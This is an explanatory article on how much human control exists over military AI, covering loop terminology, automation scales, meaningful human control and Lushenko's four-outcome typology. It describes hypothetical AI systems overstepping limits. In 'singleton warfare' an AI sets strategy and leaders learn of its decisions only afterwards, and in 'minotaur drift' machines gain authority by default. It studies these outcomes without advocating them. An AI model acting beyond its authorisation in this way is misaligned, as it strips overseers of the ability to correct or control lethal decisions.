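# Possible outcomes of AI-enabled warfare and the degree of human control in each

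## What human control over military AI means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software used by armed forces for tasks that once needed a person's eyes or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in drone footage or ranking possible targets. Military decision-support software dates from the 1970s, when it relied on complex decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Newer systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data.

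As machines take on more military work, much of the debate about them now concerns human control, a phrase that writers use in different ways. Some mean that a person approves each strike, while others consider it enough that a person set the machine's limits before launch. Distinguishing such positions requires a few terms, most of them military.

### Levels of war and the steps of an attack

Armed forces sort their decisions by scale. Tactical decisions concern single fights, operational decisions concern campaigns, and strategic decisions concern the aims and overall direction of a war. *Levels of War*, an old US Army training text, loosely ties these levels to the size of the force. Tactics belong to the corps (tens of thousands of soldiers) and smaller units, and campaigns belong mostly to the headquarters above the corps. The operational level is the newest and most disputed. Western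 doctrine formally adopted it only in the 1980s, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and critics still dispute that it is a separate level. The division is still useful here because human control can be tight at one level and loose at another. For example, an army might require a soldier to approve every shot while its generals take their campaign plan from an AI program.

Targeting connects the levels. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each, and says it happens at all three levels. Deliberate targeting deals with targets known early enough to include in a plan, and dynamic targeting deals with those identified too late for that. For dynamic targeting, US forces use six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These are colloquially called the "kill chain",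 according to The Lightning Press's *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the wording to a 1996 speech, with "engage" and "assess" added later. In the speech, Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface.

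In an attack, somebody has to find a possible target, identify it, decide what to do about it, strike, and assess the result. Software can play a part in every step.

Finding targets mostly means sifting sensor data. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, which merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and uses image-recognition models to pick out and follow vehicles and structures. Identifying a target means establishing that the object is what it seems to be. Italy's national comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places this "positive identification" in the "fix" step of dynamic targeting. Software can help by finding correlations. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard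 and Bruun (2025) give the example of a program that flags a man because his daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. At the deciding step, programs can propose a munition, compare courses of action or estimate the harm to civilians nearby. During the strike, software may track the target for a human shooter or carry out the engagement alone. Afterwards, it can help estimate the damage.

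In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) found that most reported examples related to the use of force were operational or tactical, with few details available about strategic ones. They also warn against looking only at software with an obvious link to a weapon. A program that schedules trucks and ammunition affects which attacks are possible the following week, even though it doesn't pick targets.

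### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It does not have to contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or plans to a human, who formally decides. It may describe the situation (these vehicles are in this valley), predict what will happen (they will probably move north) or prescribe an action (hit the bridge first), and many systems do more than one of these.

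Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems in two ways. An autonomous weapon operates only while a mission is under way, whereas decision support can be used throughout the targeting process. The two also differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, but the same mistake by a decision-support system harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it. Experiments can measure how often people believe wrong outputs, a tendency called automation bias.

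For a decade diplomats talked mostly about autonomous weapons. SIPRI reports in its review of 2025 that the discussion widened in 2023, and that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine made AI decision support a higher priority.

Changing a setting can turn a machine from something close to decision support into an autonomous weapon. The US Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that systems have to be categorised by their use, not their hardware. Wood and colleagues similarly want a statement for each system of whether its role in a decision is to inform, recommend or execute.

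### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for human control describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. An imaginary air-defence gun that guards an airfield against rockets and drones can illustrate all three positions. The gun's radar and software detect an incoming object, classify it and work out where to aim.

The gun has the same radar, barrel and software on all three settings. On the first, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, so the human is *in the loop*. On the second, it fires as soon as an object meets its criteria, but an operator watches a screen and can stop it, so the human is *on the loop*. On the third, the operator switches the gun on and cannot guide or override it afterwards, so the human is *out of the loop* (many authors write "off the loop").

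The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are too coarse to describe human control, although they are easy to remember and regulators like them. They indicate that a person is present but not what that person can do. Suppose a rocket is eight seconds away from a base. The operator in the loop sees a symbol that the gun's own software has coloured red, and has perhaps three seconds to press a button under standing orders to protect the base. A different operator, on the loop, watches a slow drone approach for two minutes on a good camera, with clear authority to hold fire. The second operator has the looser label but far more control, because of the extra time, better information and clearer authority.

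Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental", a reassuring presence with no effect on the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues record a similar worry about people becoming "rubber stamps" for a program's recommendations. Bode adds that discussing control in terms of a human in the loop draws attention to the last moments before an attack and away from the preparation of the data, which may already have settled much of the result.

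In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised a finer scale of ten levels of automation while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. The shortened form now in general use is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
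| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it |
| 10 | Acts on its own and ignores the person |

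On this scale, "in the loop" covers levels 1 to 5. The term applies both to an officer who weighs every option and to one who says yes or no to a single suggestion. Level 6 is the clearest case of "on the loop". At level 7, an operator may still be able to stop the system from firing again, but only after it has fired.

The scale has gaps. Level 6 allows a limited time without specifying whether that is two seconds or ten minutes, and none of the levels covers what the person knows. A single number also describes a process of several steps poorly. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed this last problem by rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A targeting cell could then be rated as highly automated in acquiring and analysing information but barely automated in carrying out the action,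 which roughly describes a decision-support system whose user still fires the weapon.

### Conditions for meaningful control

Because a human's presence is not enough to ensure control, campaigners and scholars looked for a stronger standard. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013 while urging the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over "individual attacks", a phrase that later caused considerable difficulty. States have since moved towards other official wordings, but the idea has survived.

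*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) includes a typical list, by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, of the conditions for meaningful human control. The user must be able to make a conscious and informed decision, with adequate information about the target, the system and the context. The system must be predictable, transparent, reliable and adequately tested. Operators need training, and humans must be able to act and intervene in time.

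Most of these conditions concern the state of the person and the quality of the machine, and hardly anyone would object to them. The last condition is contentious because, taken strictly, it excludes any weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The list also doesn't specify how much predictability or information is enough, and Lushenko says it is unclear how best to measure meaningful control.

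In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more philosophical account of human control, with two tests. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Under "tracing", the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. They concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking test because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law demands or adjust to everything morally relevant around them.

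### Control in advance or at the moment of attack

The sharpest dispute is over when humans must exercise control. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016, "Humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations." On this view, a person must be involved when force is applied, so a fully autonomous weapon is by definition not under human control.

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends the opposite answer in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026). Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon executes them. Wood argues that control over the policy loop is enough, even if nobody is in the firing loop.

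The argument depends on how much a person can decide beforehand. Hardware limits what a weapon can do: one with a range of five miles cannot hit a distant city, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tower block. The user can also limit where and when the weapon operates. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that senses radar returns, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers have stopped work but enemy tanks are still in the field. The user also sets the targeting parameters, for instance by requiring matching readings from several sensors, raising the confidence threshold or loading a list of markings that the weapon must not strike. Each choice removes possible outcomes. If the user wants every armoured vehicle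 in one grid square destroyed and the weapon does that, it has acted as an extension of the user's will.

Wood then argues that a rule strict enough to exclude autonomous weapons would also exclude many existing weapons. Many anti-missile defences work without anyone in or on the loop, and few people object to them. Munitions that scatter many warheads might count as many "individual attacks", none of which the person firing can inspect. Mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery shells have all left human hands before they explode. Wood therefore suspects that some versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) responds to the related charge that autonomous weapons break the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, arguing that the critics misread this duty.

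The case against control in advance predates Wood's paper, and its strongest argument concerns what happens after launch. If the crew of one of those tanks climbed out to surrender twenty minutes into the mission, a person watching could call off the attack, but a weapon that matches noise, weight and radar profile would have no way to detect the surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this inflexibility, and careful planning does not remove it. Blanchard and Bruun similarly observe that any forecast a user makes of what an autonomous weapon will do contains some uncertainty that cannot be reduced, and that harm can follow because the user could not foresee every eventuality or was not required to.

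Wood argues that people never fully control outcomes, only the processes they set going. A grenadier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade, even if it kills a civilian nobody knew was there. On Wood's account, a man who fires blindly into the air also controls his gun, but uses that control criminally. This account is consistent, but it sets a low bar for control. Whether an attack was decent or lawful then depends almost entirely on other rules, and a critic could fairly ask what "meaningful" adds to the phrase "meaningful human control".

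Some of the disagreement is therefore about wording, since one side calls a bad attack "uncontrolled" and the other calls the same attack "controlled but unlawful". The rest depends on the time between launch and impact. A grenade takes seconds, but a weapon that searches an area for hours acts on information that may be out of date. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with distance in space and time, that responsible use needs narrow limits on both, and that the argument does not cover weapons that keep learning in the field. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and know their equipment. Under these conditions, control in advance seems sound for a short mission against tanks in empty country, but much weaker in a town, where civilians move about and the relevant facts change by the minute.

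The two camps may disagree less than their slogans suggest. Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Moyes, wrote in 2024 that it "is not, and has never been, an argument for direct physical control".

### Distributed agency

Wood also argues that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think the engagement through beforehand, whereas the user of a decision-support system starts from the machine's recommendation. In Wood's view, a user who merely defers to that recommendation has "offloaded" their will and has no meaningful control, even if they formally make every decision. Wood says the two cases differ in where the real decision is made, responding to the possible objection that a commander who sets a recommendation system's parameters is doing just what the user of an autonomous weapon does.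 Wood concedes that good design and training can keep users of decision-support systems from offloading their will in this way.

Bode doubts that decisions are made at any single point. She uses the term *distributed agency* for a capacity to make choices and act that arises from the interaction of people and machines and belongs to neither alone. For example, an analyst may have a ranked list of forty possible targets and time to examine only ten. The analyst chooses among those ten, but the software has shaped the decision because its ranking excluded the other thirty. That ranking reflects engineers' choices about which data to use and a commander's choices about what to look for.

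This picture conflicts with the way Western armed forces usually describe the relationship between people and AI. Bode finds that US and British documents treat AI as a tool subordinate to a human user and divide tasks according to what people and machines each do best. Engineers have criticised that approach for decades, because handing a task to a machine changes the task left to the person. For example, an operator relieved of searching has to stay alert while watching a system search, which people do badly.

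Bode places working practices on a spectrum, with more room for human agency at one end and more for the machine at the other. Two units with identical software could sit far apart on it. Control also usually involves more than one person and one program. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe "kill webs", in which several systems and many people feed one another's decisions. This makes it harder to name the person answerable for a strike, although ensuring that someone is answerable was a major purpose of meaningful human control. It also changes what an observer would have to record to know whether people are in control, such as how long operators look at recommendations and how often they reject them.

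## Four outcomes from two questions: what is decided, and who oversees it

Terms such as "in the loop" suit a gun or a missile battery better than a whole war, in which generals and governments also make decisions. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lushenko (2023), who teaches at the US Army War College, proposed a typology that covers all these decisions. It sorts AI-enabled warfare by the level of the decisions in which AI takes part (tactical or strategic) and the type of oversight (human or machine).

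At the tactical level, AI mainly shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, by quickly sorting sensor data and generating targeting options. At the strategic level, it helps leaders match their aims to methods and resources, and Lushenko allows that it might one day write the strategy. Human oversight means people keep control of the decision. The MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, can fly on autopilot and adjust its altitude for the weather, but people make the targeting decisions. Under machine oversight, people have little or no say, even over targets.

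| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare, or the "AI general" |

"Centaur warfighting" comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. A centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body, so a person directs and the machine supplies the strength. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, so in minotaur warfare a machine controls people in combat, from foot patrols to groups of warships. "Mosaic warfare" first referred to forces made of many small units that can be recombined. Lushenko uses it for wars that leaders supervise themselves while algorithms forecast the enemy's moves, compare strategies and plan logistics. In singleton warfare, the machine has wide latitude to steer the war.

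### One strait, four defences

A hypothetical island state expects an invasion by sea. Satellite pictures show transport ships loading in ports across the strait. The defenders have missile batteries along the coast, several hundred sea drones, two infantry brigades behind the beaches and a third in reserve. Their government has larger decisions to make, such as whether to strike the ports before the ships sail and what terms it would accept to end the war.

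In centaur warfare, software combines the radar and drone pictures, marks forty vessels and proposes a missile for each. A battery commander notices that six are probably decoys, takes them off the list and orders strikes on the rest. Officers decide where the sea drones go. AI has no part in the government's choices.

Minotaur warfare reverses the roles on the coast, so the program picks the targets and sends out the orders. It tells one battery to drive four kilometres south, a platoon to leave its trench and cover a slipway, and a launcher crew to reload for a ship they cannot see. The soldiers obey without necessarily knowing why. The government, with human advisers, still decides whether to strike the ports and what it is fighting for.

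Under mosaic warfare, the AI works for the cabinet and the chiefs of staff. It forecasts the likely landing sites and compares three plans: strike the ports now, mine the strait, or let the first wave land and then cut off its supplies. It recommends the third. The ministers ask what would happen to the town behind the beach, and choose to mine the strait instead. In the pure version of this outcome, the gunners could operate their guns entirely by hand.

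In singleton warfare, the system itself chooses between those plans. It orders the strike on the ports, gives up an outlying island to save the reserve brigade, and sets the level of losses at which it will offer terms. Ministers may have authorised the system before the war, but they learn of each decision after it has taken effect.

All four defences might look identical to the crews of the landing ships, because the same missiles would arrive from the same launchers. The cells differ only in who or what composed each order and how it reached whoever carried it out, so most of the useful evidence is inside headquarters.

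### How typologies help to build theories

The cells are ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately pure versions of a thing, so no real army will match one exactly. An analyst compares a real case with the pure version to see how far it differs and in which direction.

The grid is a "property space", a set of variables whose combinations define every possible type. Two variables with two values each give four types, and each additional two-valued variable doubles the number. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, put the practical limit at five or six such variables, or 32 to 64 types, because the interactions then become very hard to manage.

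Typologies have three uses, according to a table by Colin Elman that Bennett and Elman reprint. An analyst can use one to describe a type (what is a parliamentary democracy?), classify a case (is Britain one?), or explain outcomes. An explanatory typology starts from a theory. Its variables are supposed causes, and each cell contains the outcome the theory predicts for that combination of causes. The analyst then checks whether real cases turned out as predicted.

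Lushenko's grid describes and classifies outcomes but does not explain why they occur. Its rows and columns define the outcomes, so it would be circular to say that minotaur warfare comes about because machines oversee tactical decisions. An explanation needs variables from outside the grid, such as data quality and the difficulty of judgement, which the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay use as the two dimensions of their own grid.

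*Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett, 2022) explains how to build an explanatory typology. The researcher defines the outcome, takes possible causes from existing theories, tabulates their combinations, places known cases in the table and studies some of them closely. Bennett uses the example of why governments in an epidemic sometimes isolate the sick and sometimes quarantine whole districts. The possible causes are whether the disease is airborne, whether the health system can treat many patients, and whether people can easily leave the area.

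The same method works for the strait. Suppose a theorist believes that two conditions determine who controls a coastal battery: the time available for a decision, and whether the link to headquarters still works. The predictions might look like this:

| | Link works | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| **Minutes to decide** | Staff at headquarters approve each shot | The battery's own officer decides |
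| **Seconds to decide** | Software at headquarters sends orders, and crews obey them | Each launcher selects targets and fires by itself |

This theory is only an illustration, but its predictions could turn out to be wrong. If crews with a working link and only seconds to decide still chose their own targets, the theorist would have to drop or change the theory.

A confirmed prediction of this kind would hold only for batteries in similar conditions. George and Bennett (2005), in *Case Studies and Theory Development*, call such findings contingent generalisations and think them more useful to policymakers than very general laws. They cite a theory of the different ways deterrence fails. For instance, a challenger may seize its objective in one move or test the defender with a series of limited probes. A government that knows which kind of failure it faces has a better idea of how to respond.

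### Signs that an outcome is arriving

In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast conversation with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko defends the typology by saying that researchers can test its attributes over time. To do so, they need signs that would appear under one outcome and probably not under the others. Rising spending on military AI is a poor sign because it is compatible with all four outcomes. A log entry showing that a human approved a strike isn't much better, because it would look the same whether the person considered the strike carefully or approved it out of habit.

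The signs below follow from the definitions of the cells and discriminate better.

| Outcome | What one would expect to see | Research that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Operators reject wrong recommendations far more often than right ones, even when hurried | Experiments with planted errors; records of review times and refusals |
| Minotaur | Soldiers receive orders that software composed and no officer reviewed; units stall when the software fails | Observation of exercises; tracing of orders from source to execution |
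| Mosaic | AI-generated plans reach the high command, which sometimes amends or rejects them | War games with and without AI advice; interviews and archives |
| Singleton | Strategy changes without a recorded human decision, and leaders learn of it afterwards | Tracing of strategic decisions; study of laws and orders that delegate authority |

The planted errors are essential for testing the centaur, because a refusal rate of two per cent could mean either that operators have stopped thinking or that the software is right 98 per cent of the time. Only someone who knows which recommendations were wrong can tell the difference. An experimenter who planted the errors knows this, but an investigator of a real strike may never find out.

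A simple test for the minotaur is to see what platoon leaders do when the server fails during an exercise. The software was probably advising them if they carry on with a plan of their own, and probably in command if they wait for it to come back. The test is imperfect because soldiers also wait when a human commander stops communicating.

Mosaic and singleton warfare are harder to tell apart. A cabinet that accepts every AI recommendation may have considered each one and agreed, or its approval may have become a formality. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the ministers would have chosen without the AI. A war game can approximate this by giving one group AI advice and another group none, although the players know that nobody will die. In a real war, researchers have to rely on process tracing, which means checking documents and testimony for each step that a theory predicts.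 Bennett and Elman consider such an account more persuasive when it has few gaps and its evidence also rules out rival explanations. Military secrecy is likely to leave gaps at the most important steps.

No state is known to have let software set its strategy, so there are no real cases of singleton warfare to study. Simulations in which language models play national leaders show how those models might behave in charge of a war, but they provide little evidence about whether a government would put them in charge. Early evidence would more likely come from a legal text, such as a standing order that lets a system retaliate if the leadership is dead or out of contact. Lushenko turned the four cells into scenarios for a survey of US officers, which similarly measured which forms of warfare officers would trust or support, not which are likely to emerge.

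Bennett also recommends choosing cases where a theory should easily succeed or should struggle. For the theory that speed pushes people out of decisions, missile defence in the strait should be an easy case, because crews have only seconds. If officers there still made real choices about each shot, that would count strongly against the theory. A slow counter-insurgency campaign, in which staffs have days to plan a patrol, should be a hard case. If software were still sending out the patrols there, haste could not be the cause, and a researcher would look instead at staff shortages or habits officers had brought from other operations.

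### Weaknesses of the grid

In *Explanatory Typologies in Qualitative Studies of International Politics*, Elman (2005) lists five ways to reduce the number of cells in a typology and discusses their drawbacks. One is rescaling, which means measuring a variable more coarsely. Another is pragmatic compression, which merges neighbouring cells when the division between them serves no purpose. A third is deleting cells that contain no cases, but here that would remove singleton warfare, the outcome that needs the earliest warning.

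Lushenko's oversight variable has only two levels, while Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation has ten. The grid has no clear place for an operator who has three seconds to veto a shot, and Lushenko has not drawn the line between its columns consistently. In 2023 Lushenko described the US Air Force's Loyal Wingman drone as able to find and attack targets without human oversight, which should put it in the machine column. In the 2026 article on trust in the war room, Lushenko again describes the drone as operating without human oversight, but seems to move it to the other column by discussing it under centaur warfare, alongside drones that people supervise.

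With fuzzy sets, a method that Bennett and Elman take from the sociologist Charles Ragin, a researcher could score how far a case belongs to a category from 0 to 1, rather than placing it inside or outside. A score of 0.75 means "mostly in" and 0.25 means "mostly out". The operator with the three-second veto might score 0.25 for human oversight, and one with two minutes and a good camera might score 0.75. The researcher would still need to justify the scores, preferably with data on how often operators in each position stop a mistaken attack.

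The grid also has no row for operational decisions. In the strait, these include which beach the reserve brigade will defend and which batteries will get the remaining missiles. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College describe separate tactical, operational and strategic centaurs and see the greatest danger at the operational level. A corps or division staff must respond to the fighting and make new plans at the same time. Under that pressure, it may start to accept whatever the software drafts. Barry and Wilcox call this "minotaur drift", in which machines designed for human oversight gain authority because deferring to them is quicker.

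Their evidence for it is modest. They cite a division operations officer who said that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create", and a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers, in which generative AI shifted people's thinking from gathering information towards checking it. Neither source measures what a corps staff does in combat. Still, the argument is plausible enough that leaving out the operational level looks like a mistake, because merging it with an adjacent level would hide where a shift from human to machine control might begin.

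A more serious problem is that "machine oversight" has two meanings. Lushenko introduces it with "killer robots", which attack with no human in the decision, and then defines minotaur warfare as machine control of humans. A sea drone that hunts landing ships alone fits the first meaning, while a program that orders a platoon out of its trench fits the second. The platoon leader can refuse the order, ask for a reason or quietly ignore it, and a bad order puts the platoon's lives at risk. The drone has no one aboard who could refuse an order or be killed by a bad one. Evidence that an army is buying autonomous drones therefore does not show that its soldiers will take orders from software, although both belong in the same column.

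Writers also disagree about which level of decision each label describes. Henschke, who argued with Robert Sparrow that future teams would be minotaurs, says in the conversation with Lushenko that the AI's decisions will probably be strategic, while people do "the dirty work" in the field. Lushenko uses "minotaur" for tactical decisions. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies "centaur" to planners at the strategic level, where Lushenko's term for warfare under human oversight is "mosaic warfare". Two authors who both predict minotaurs may therefore be predicting different things.

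Finally, one force can occupy several cells at once. The island state might let software run its missile defences, have officers approve every attack on a ship, and give its cabinet an AI adviser. It would then be practising minotaur, centaur and mosaic warfare. Even if each level had only one arrangement, a state could choose at each between no AI, AI under human oversight and AI under machine oversight. Two levels give nine combinations rather than four, and adding the operational level gives 27. That is still below the practical limit that Bennett and Elman suggest, so a fuller version would be workable. It would treat the four names as labels for particular decisions and describe a force by listing the labels that apply.

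### Sequences and spectrums

The main alternatives to the grid place human control on a single scale. In the most familiar one, people move from in the loop to on the loop and then out of it. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes human operators as "falling off the loop" because biological limits prevent them from keeping up with AI, and expects today's narrow systems to become more general over the coming decades.

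Unlike the grid, a sequence has a direction and suggests a cause, the growing gap in speed between people and machines. But a one-way sequence assumes that movement cannot reverse, which has to be shown. The crew of a Patriot battery can switch it from automatic to manual fire, and a government could tighten its rules after a disaster. A researcher could instead record movement between cells in both directions and look for the cause of each move. Bennett and Elman separate these two tasks, distinguishing typologies that only chart change from those that also explain it.

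Recent spectrums of human-AI relationships divide the line more finely. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, names five positions:

- **Pure Human:** AI stays out because it would make the outcome worse.
- **Centaur:** people frame the problem and keep the final decision, with help from AI.
- **Co-equal:** people and AI can each change the direction of the work.
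- **Minotaur:** AI drives the decision, while people supervise or handle exceptions.
- **Pure AI:** people stay out because they would make the outcome worse.

Jadad, a medical researcher, wrote the scheme for leaders of organisations, not for armies, but it fixes two of the grid's faults. First, it separates Minotaur from Pure AI, so a program that directs soldiers is no longer in the same category as a drone that hunts for targets on its own. Second, Jadad applies the spectrum to one limited task or decision at a time and allows several positions within a single decision. A naval staff might choose its aim without AI, work out a plan with a model and leave the firing to software. To place each stage on the spectrum, an observer asks who framed the problem, who produced the options, who could redirect the work and who answers for the result.

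The two end positions are awkward, however, because they mix a description with a judgement about performance. An army that was short of staff might exclude people from a decision and get worse results. No human would be involved in that decision, but it would not fit Pure AI, which is defined by the reason for excluding them. The scheme is also purely conceptual, and Jadad allows that the positions may make no consistent difference to performance.

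Bode's spectrum of distributed agency has no fixed positions. Bode proposes tracking how working practices move along it over time, which makes gradual change visible. For example, the average time spent reviewing a target might fall from ten minutes to one over a year with no change in the rules. The grid would not show this change until somebody decided that the unit had crossed into the machine column. But a continuous spectrum gives no threshold at which a commander or regulator should step in.

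The grid's advantage over these lines is that it includes the level of war. Suppose that in one state, software commands platoons while ministers plan the war without AI. In another, officers approve every shot, but the cabinet chooses among strategies that an AI has drafted. A single scale of human control would have to rank these two states, and there is no obvious way to do so, because the first has given up more control over its soldiers' movements while the second has let an AI shape its war aims.

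## People directing machines or machines directing people

At the tactical level, some writers expect soldiers to direct machines and others expect machines to direct soldiers. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted US policy on autonomous weapons, argued for the first arrangement in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke replied in 2023 that the second was more likely. Both sides predict what armies will do and argue about what they should do, and they don't always distinguish the two.

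### The case for centaurs

Scharre starts from the premise that people and machines have complementary strengths. Machines are faster and more precise than people, but they are brittle, meaning they fail in situations their designers did not plan for. People can notice when an order makes no sense. A soldier given the coordinates of their own base as a target would assume a mistake, while an autonomous weapon might fire.

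Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can play in an attack. An *essential operator* does something the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it. A *moral agent* judges whether the attack is justified. A *fail-safe* stops the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the circumstances change.

Scharre's example is from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of a US F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew were filling all three roles. A satellite-guided bomb would have needed no steering, but a crew that could still watch the target and abort the attack would have kept the other two roles. Scharre expects automation to take over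 the operator's role in many weapons, but thinks the other two will be far harder to automate.

Scharre's model for this division of labour is the C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system), a radar-directed rapid-fire gun that protects US bases. Its radars track incoming rounds, and its software marks off a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. The system could in theory complete the whole engagement alone, but an operator first confirms that each target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market. Because the gun needs approval for every target, a single error can't turn into a string of them. Patriot batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, shortly before the C-RAM was designed, which gave US forces a reason to want this protection.

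However, the approval has to be real. Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" in automation for the Patriot shootdowns and warns that the same attitude would leave a human in the loop "in name only". He also accepts that some attacks come too fast for individual approval. At least 30 countries already had defensive weapons with a mode in which the operator can intervene but does not authorise each attack.

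Jamming can cut the link a person needs to supervise a drone, so an army has to decide beforehand what the drone may do if the link fails. In Scharre's terms, a fail-safe drone may attack only targets that people have already approved, a fail-dangerous drone may also defend itself, and a fail-deadly drone may attack any suitable target it finds. Scharre saw some value in limited self-defence but doubted that armies needed the fail-deadly setting for offensive operations.

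### What happened to the chess analogy

Scharre's evidence that human-machine teams perform best came from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and a year later founded "advanced" or "centaur" chess, in which a person plays with a program's help. The program catches blunders, while the person manages the strategy and tells the program which moves to examine more deeply. A 2015 article on the website Breaking Defense, excerpted by CNAS, recounted how two amateurs with three PCs won a $20,000 tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. It noted that such teams had obvious appeal for armed forces uneasy about letting robots decide to use lethal force. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) still applied advanced chess to military AI.

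A footnote in Scharre's 2016 report identified the main problem with pairing humans with machines. When chess players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human added nothing to the computer's play and might introduce errors. Scharre expected that time limit to lengthen as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. In *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023), a recorded exchange with Sparrow from the US Army War College, he said this had happened and that "the human just gets in the way."

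Correspondence chess is the fairest remaining test, because players have days for each move and the rules allow them to use computers. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by the winner of the 32nd world championship, describes how difficult it has become to win at the highest level. That doesn't quite prove that the players are useless, since two strong human-machine teams would also draw most of their games. A LessWrong post, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, suggests with low confidence that people still help by choosing which lines the computer should analyse. If so, their role is now rather like that of the "shepherd" Kasparov later described, who picks the right program for a job and lets it do the work.

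Chess is a doubtful analogy for war because its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. The early success of centaurs in chess was therefore weak evidence that they would win battles, and their later decline doesn't show that they will lose them. Chess also has no civilians, and a player never has to ask whether a winning move is justified, so the analogy covers people only as operators, not as moral agents. The analogy's collapse weakens the claim that human involvement improves performance but doesn't affect Scharre's moral argument.

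### The case for minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke (2023) conclude in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that an army can more easily replace the person who decides than the person who carries things, because AI "heads" are better than robot "bodies". They base this on the history of AI. Early researchers expected chess and mathematics to be the hard problems because people find them hard. Machines mastered those fairly early but struggled to see, walk and handle objects, which small children do without effort, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

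Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has hidden how hard physical work is for machines. The air has few obstacles, and a drone doesn't have to open a door or pick anything up. On land, robots have to cope with mud, snow, forests and towns, and somebody must move ammunition, build defences and clear buildings. Warships need people to load weapons and service engines. But software can combine drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals to identify targets in near real time. Sparrow and Henschke answer the objection that machines lack the judgement to select targets by arguing that the setting sometimes makes the judgement easy. If every tank in an area is a legitimate target, a machine only has to tell tanks from civilian vehicles.

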